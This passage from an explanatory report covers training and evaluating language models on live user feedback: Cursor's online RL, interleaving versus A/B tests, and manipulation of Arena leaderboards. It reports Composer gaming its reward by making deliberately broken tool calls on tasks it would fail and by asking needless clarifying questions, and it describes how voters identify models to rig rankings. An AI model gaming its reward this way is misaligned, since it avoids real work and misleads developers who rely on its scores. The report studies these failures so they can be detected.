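The fastest feedback loops that companies have described are in programming tools. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit and lets them accept it with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes training the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

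The post explains the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when *p* is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. If the 28% is a relative increase, as seems likely, the new model would make 79 and users would accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. Programmers would get roughly as much useful code as before, but unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

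Cursor retrains this often because its method requires feedback on the current model's suggestions. Once an update changes the model, the existing feedback applies to the previous version, so Cursor has to collect more. GitHub, by comparison, reports several major updates to its own edit-suggestion model since launch.

The software also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the user does anything other than press Tab, or doesn't press it within 10 seconds. In Copilot Arena, the median time to accept the bottom completion was 9 seconds, so a 10-second limit would have recorded many careful acceptances as rejections. A model trained on that data would learn to favour code that people can approve quickly.

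Cursor later applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

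The post also describes two ways in which Composer earned better scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad outcomes.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply. The team noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

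Scoring inaction at zero makes sense in Tab, because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for work, so doing nothing is a failure, and scoring it at zero created the loophole. Developers of chat products face the same choice when they decide how to count a refusal, a clarifying question or a response that nobody rates.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to succeed with such tricks in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. Their two examples only partly support this. Real users were involved in both, but the rewards built from their behaviour still favoured the tricks until engineers changed the rules. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which was not true in either example.

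### Does a checkable outcome make the loop safer?

Code has an advantage over conversation because some of its results, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't depend on anyone's opinion. Tying the reward to such a result removes the simplest way to cheat, which is to persuade the user that something worked when it didn't. In the simulated booking task, the assistant would have gained nothing by lying about the ticket if it had earned its reward only when a ticket existed.

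In programming tools, some feedback signals are stronger evidence of good code than others. Accepting a suggestion shows that it looked right to the programmer, perhaps after a few seconds. An edit that is still in the code later may have survived more scrutiny, or nobody may have looked at it again. Passing tests is stronger evidence, but only about what the tests cover.

A model can also avoid the check instead of faking a success. Composer kept failed edits from counting, first by making broken tool calls and then by asking questions. A checkable outcome therefore helps only if the developer scores every attempt, including those that produced nothing to check. Even then, if the booking assistant lost points whenever a user left without a ticket, it could learn to pressure people who had sensibly changed their minds.

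Checks also take time. Composer's users usually react to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as models take on longer tasks in the background. They also expect it to be clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Slower feedback means fewer updates, so a developer may be tempted to return to a quicker, weaker signal. Advice about a marriage or a career may have no outcome that anyone could check, and Meta's heart reward had its largest effect in uses close to these.

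### Do users' tastes change too?

The feedback loop could also change what users prefer. People who talk to a cheerful assistant every day may come to expect cheerfulness and mark down a plain response that they would once have liked. Weighting votes by the chance that a response was seen wouldn't correct this, because the votes would accurately reflect what people now prefer.

There is little direct evidence. Williams and colleagues cite work on recommender systems showing that a system trained to maximize feedback can have an incentive to change its users, and they list people's beliefs and preferences among the things a language model could exploit. Their simulated users didn't develop new tastes. People might instead tire of exclamation marks and compliments as they see more of them, and new feedback would then train the model to use fewer.

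Votes can shift even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose 500 of an assistant's users prefer a cheerful style and 500 prefer a plain one. The company makes the assistant more cheerful, and after each update a fifth of the remaining plain-style users leave. Their number falls to 400 and then to 320, so the share of users who favour cheerfulness rises from 50% to 56% and then to 61%. The company would see support for cheerfulness grow because users who prefer the plain style are leaving.

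To separate these explanations, a company could keep a random group of users on the old model for several months, then show both groups the same pairs of responses. If those who had used the cheerful model chose cheerful responses more often, either their tastes had changed or people who preferred plainer responses had left. The company could tell which by comparing each person's choices with those they made before the experiment. Pandey and colleagues saw a difficulty with such experiments in search, because an engine's earlier choices have lasting effects on which pages people link to and visit. A chat company has a similar problem if its users have already spent years with models trained on their feedback, because even the group on the old model wouldn't show what people wanted before the loop began.

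## How can a team check a quick preference verdict?

Search engineers tested interleaving on pairs of rankers where they already knew which was better, and then compared its verdicts with those of slower A/B tests. A team can check quick preference verdicts on language-model responses in the same way.

### Comparisons with a known answer

The simplest check is to compare a model with itself. The team sets up the same model under two labels, sends both through the whole system, and collects votes. If one label clearly wins, something other than quality is affecting the result. For example, one copy may run on a slower server or appear on the left more often than the other.

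Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, effectively ran this check on Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, a gap that corresponds to a 52.4% win rate for the higher-scoring copy. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The votes therefore passed the check, but four other models ranked between the two copies on the leaderboard, so its ranks were more precise than the votes could support.

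In every interleaving test, Airbnb's engineers count how many listings each ranker contributed and how often each came first, and they discard the experiment if the counts are uneven. In their published example, no difference exceeded 0.02%. A chat team could count how often each model appears on the left, finishes loading first or fails to load.

Balancing these counts doesn't remove every bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured the left response in these comparisons, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Randomly placing responses on the left or right can't cancel the second bias. Arena now estimates both effects along with the models' scores.

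The team also needs a comparison that one side is expected to lose. Chapelle and colleagues deliberately made their rankers worse to create such comparisons, and Airbnb built a test ranker that moved a randomly chosen listing to the top. Airbnb's interleaving test detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the site's traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

For a language model, the damaged version could be the current model with one necessary step deleted from every fifth response. For example, the intact response about bread says to test the yeast in warm water and start again if it doesn't foam, and the damaged one leaves out the second part. If voters who notice the gap choose the intact response and everyone else chooses at random, the intact model's win rate is

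50% + ½ × share of responses damaged × share of voters who notice

If a fifth of the responses are damaged and half the voters notice, the undamaged version gets 55% of the votes, a preference that takes about 780 votes to detect. If only one voter in ten notices, its share is 51%, which takes about 19,600 votes to detect.

The team can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how many voters noticed the missing step. If the intact model wins 53% of the votes, about 30% of voters noticed it. This estimate is useful because voters who miss most errors can prefer a less accurate model for its style.

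A team can damage responses in different ways to test for different voter mistakes. Changing a response to recommend testing the yeast in boiling water, which would kill it, tests whether voters catch factual errors, because the wrong advice reads as smoothly as the correct advice. Adding a compliment to each response and changing nothing else tests whether they reward flattery.

This check gives some users responses the team knows are worse. The team can limit the harm by damaging only low-stakes answers, and by showing only paid testers any false statements that someone might act on.

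Behavioural signals need the same check. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The leaderboard was based partly on signals such as retries and file downloads. One score, steerability, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that got everything right the first time earned none. Comparing a model with a copy that made simple mistakes and then fixed them would have exposed this problem. Arena changed the score in September.

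### Does the quick verdict match the slow one?

Damaged versions are usually much worse than the original, whereas most real changes are small. To see how interleaving handles real changes, Airbnb's engineers collected 29 rankers they had tested both by interleaving and in an A/B test. The two methods showed an effect in the same direction 82% of the time, and the sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.6. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic that the A/B tests did.

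With only 29 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. The engineers also left out rankers they had changed substantially between the two tests, so the figure doesn't apply to those.

Agreement of 82% is good enough for screening. Suppose a team has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are better than the current one and 80 are worse, and the quick test classifies 82% of each group correctly. About 16 of the better models and 14 of the worse ones would pass, so the team would have about 30 models left to test more carefully instead of 100.

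| | Pass the quick test | Fail the quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the current model | 16 | 4 |
| Worse than the current model | 14 | 66 |

The team can now run about 30 A/B tests instead of 100 and still keep 16 of the 20 good candidates. But if it skipped those tests and launched every model that passed the quick check, nearly half of its launches would make the product worse. That share grows as real improvements become rarer.

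Some disagreement between A/B tests and interleaving tests is noise. In *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated how much to expect at Amazon. A test gets the direction of an effect wrong 16% of the time if the true effect is as large as the test's standard error, and about 2% of the time if it is twice as large. An A/B test with the 16% error rate and an interleaving test with the 2% rate would therefore disagree about 17% of the time, even if both measured the same thing. Across 75 pairs of experiments, with three measures of user behaviour each, the methods disagreed about as often as expected from noise alone.

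Airbnb's engineers found at least one disagreement between interleaving and an A/B test that had a different cause. They had built a ranker to improve a second objective without reducing bookings. In the A/B test, bookings stayed level, but the ranker clearly lost when interleaved. Its listings looked less attractive next to listings that the other ranker had chosen only for how likely guests were to book them.

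The same could happen to a chat model trained to give shorter answers. Users might be content with a short answer on its own but choose the longer one when they see both. More votes would only make that model's loss look more certain, so the team would need an A/B test to find out whether users given only short answers missed anything.

Airbnb avoids this contrast with another method. It computes both rankers' lists but shows each user only one, then checks how high the other ranker would have placed the listing the user booked. Over 30 experiments, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. A code editor could try something similar by comparing the code a programmer finally keeps with both models' suggestions. But the comparison would favor the suggestion on screen, because it influences what the programmer writes. The method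 suits ordinary chat less well, since two good explanations may share few words.

Bi and colleagues also used their 75 pairs to convert interleaving results into A/B results. They fitted a line through zero, which makes the predicted A/B effect a constant times the interleaving effect, and gave noisier experiments less weight. For one new ranker, the line predicted a fall of 0.32% in a measure of user behaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.21% to 0.43%. The A/B test found a fall of 0.15%, with an interval from a fall of 0.42% to a rise of 0.12%. The interleaving test used 1.15% as many samples as the A/B test. For a second measure, the predicted fall was 0.07% and the A/B test found a rise of 0.15%, but both intervals included zero, so neither test established whether the measure rose or fell.

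A chat company could build the same record from side-by-side win rates and A/B results. OpenAI looks at both before a launch, but in its account of the April 2025 update it doesn't report how often they have agreed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and at that rate it would take almost six years to match Airbnb's 29 pairs. To collect enough pairs sooner, a company would have to include candidates that it tested but never released.

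Even if a quick method matched A/B tests perfectly, that would show only that it predicts their results. Those results can be misleading, as with the April 2025 update, whose A/B test was favourable.

### The luck of the winner

Each additional comparison adds another chance of declaring a false winner. Bi and colleagues compared ten rankers in all 45 possible pairs. If the rankers had been equally good, a 10% risk of error in each comparison would have produced four or five false winners on average. They divided the 10% by 45 (the Bonferroni correction), which limits the risk of even one false winner to at most 10%. One ranker still beat all the others, five tied behind it, and the remaining four fell into three lower levels.

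With the correction, a two-sided comparison needs about two and a half times as much data. Bi and colleagues mention the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a less strict option. It limits the expected share of false winners among those reported. This is often enough for screening because a later A/B test can catch the mistakes.

Picking the best of several variants creates the same problem. Suppose a company trains ten variants exactly as good as its current model and compares each with it over 1,000 votes. Each variant's true win rate is 50%, but chance typically moves the observed rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and the company will pick the variant with the highest observed rate.

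| Equal variants tested | Average win rate of the best one | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 22% |
| 27 | 53.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 72% |

A team can check the winner by collecting another 1,000 votes on it and discarding the old ones. If its lead was due to chance, its win rate in the new votes will be 50% on average. If the team instead keeps the old votes and adds 9,000 new ones, the false lead of the best of ten shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.24.

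Checking a single test repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team looks at the results ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as they are significant, that risk rises from 5% to about 19%. Fixing the number of votes in advance avoids this.

### Private variants on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models anonymously and see their scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates that score. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

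Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about the size of the effect. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In its reply, Arena puts the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. A calculation like the one for the table gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause. Singh and colleagues' simulation drew variants of differing quality, so its larger gains include the benefit of finding a better variant. Arena argues that helping developers find better variants is a good thing.

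Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response didn't address the incentive to test dozens of variants and hide all the scores but one.

Even 11 points can matter when models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate implies a gap of about 56 points over 19 places, or about three points per place, so 11 points would move a model three or four places.

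Hays and colleagues simulated developers who submit several copies of one model and care only about the copy that ranks highest. They treated Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the true scores and generated new votes from them. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

Their solution is to make developers rank their own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model that score 1,069 and 1,052. If it ranked the 1,052 copy first, both get 1,052. If it ranked the other first, both keep their scores. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, so submitting two is no better on average than submitting one. The drawback is that an unlucky score for the first-ranked model also lowers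 the score of a good model ranked below it. A team can use the same idea internally by writing down which variant it expects to win before it sees any votes.

Arena now relies mainly on new votes. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets any developer test several variants privately. But if a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release.

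New votes don't help if a developer has trained for the test. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. A team can reduce this risk in its own tests by using users and prompts it didn't train on.

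### Votes that don't cancel

Suppose two equally good models have split 10,000 votes evenly. If 1,000 more people vote at random, they add about 500 votes to each side, and the win rate stays near 50%. If those 1,000 people instead agree to vote for model A, A gets 6,000 of 11,000 votes, or 54.5%. Randomizing the order of the responses and hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this if the voters can recognize A's responses.

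Voters can often identify the model behind a response. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did so with over 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. In an offline simulation of Arena without defences, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, by Min, Pang and colleagues, describes a similar attack in which a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text, can reveal the target model.

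Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, including logins, and estimate that these make an attack substantially more expensive. But logins reduce privacy and convenience for honest visitors, and may discourage some of them from voting.

A test that a company runs inside its own product is harder to attack because outsiders don't know which models are being compared. The company still has to watch for a few accounts that vote unusually often or always the same way. Excluding them can remove sincere users with strong tastes, so the company should set the exclusion rule before it knows which model the rule would help.

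### Safeguards beyond the vote

Even if voters are honest and the count is correct, the result can't reveal faults that voters don't notice or that they enjoy. A team needs other evidence to find those faults, and that evidence takes more work to collect.

Expert reviewers can look for problems that nobody has thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the company overruled them. But their time is expensive. At five minutes per comparison, 500 comparisons take about 42 hours, and they can reliably detect a preference only if the win rate is at least about 56%. Experts are therefore more useful for finding and explaining faults than for adding votes. OpenAI also acknowledges that its reviewers rely partly on taste, so letting them block a launch gives a few employees' preferences a lot of weight.

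Tests for accuracy and sycophancy are easier to repeat. A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who insists on a wrong answer, and count how often the model abandons the right one. Such a test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. Before the April 2025 update, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while the company used tests for false statements and deception more to track progress.

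Each blocking test can also stop a good model by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a good model would fail at least one 64% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence to fail a model reduces false alarms but lets more real faults through. The company can instead retest a failed model on new questions, which takes time and requires a reserve of questions that its developers haven't used for training.

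Some harms take months to appear. Keeping a random group of users on the old model could reveal them, but that group misses improvements, including safety fixes, and the company has to keep running a model it wants to retire. With five updates a year, the new model will also be replaced at least twice before a six-month study ends.

The company could instead track the effects of a training difference across several updates, for example by training one group's models without users' ratings. It would have to train and maintain two versions each time. The results would come too late to stop the first launch, but they could change how the company trains later models.

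Counting users instead of votes takes less work, since it needs no new data, only a record of who cast each vote. Airbnb counts each user once, which keeps a few very active people from deciding the result and gives a realistic margin of error. Suppose 100 users cast ten votes each, and any two votes by the same user have a correlation of 0.2 because the user likes one model's style. The 1,000 votes are then only as informative as about 357 independent ones. Comparing a model with itself wouldn't reveal this correlation, because a user's taste can't favour either of two identical models.

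An analysis by user also lets the company look separately at people who may be at particular risk, but studying a small group takes a lot of data. Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 votes, so if the group casts 2% of the votes, the company needs 245,000 in total. It also has to know who belongs to the group, which may mean recording sensitive information such as users' mental health. Paying trained reviewers to read a sample of conversations from users who consent would take far less data, though those users may not be the ones most at risk.
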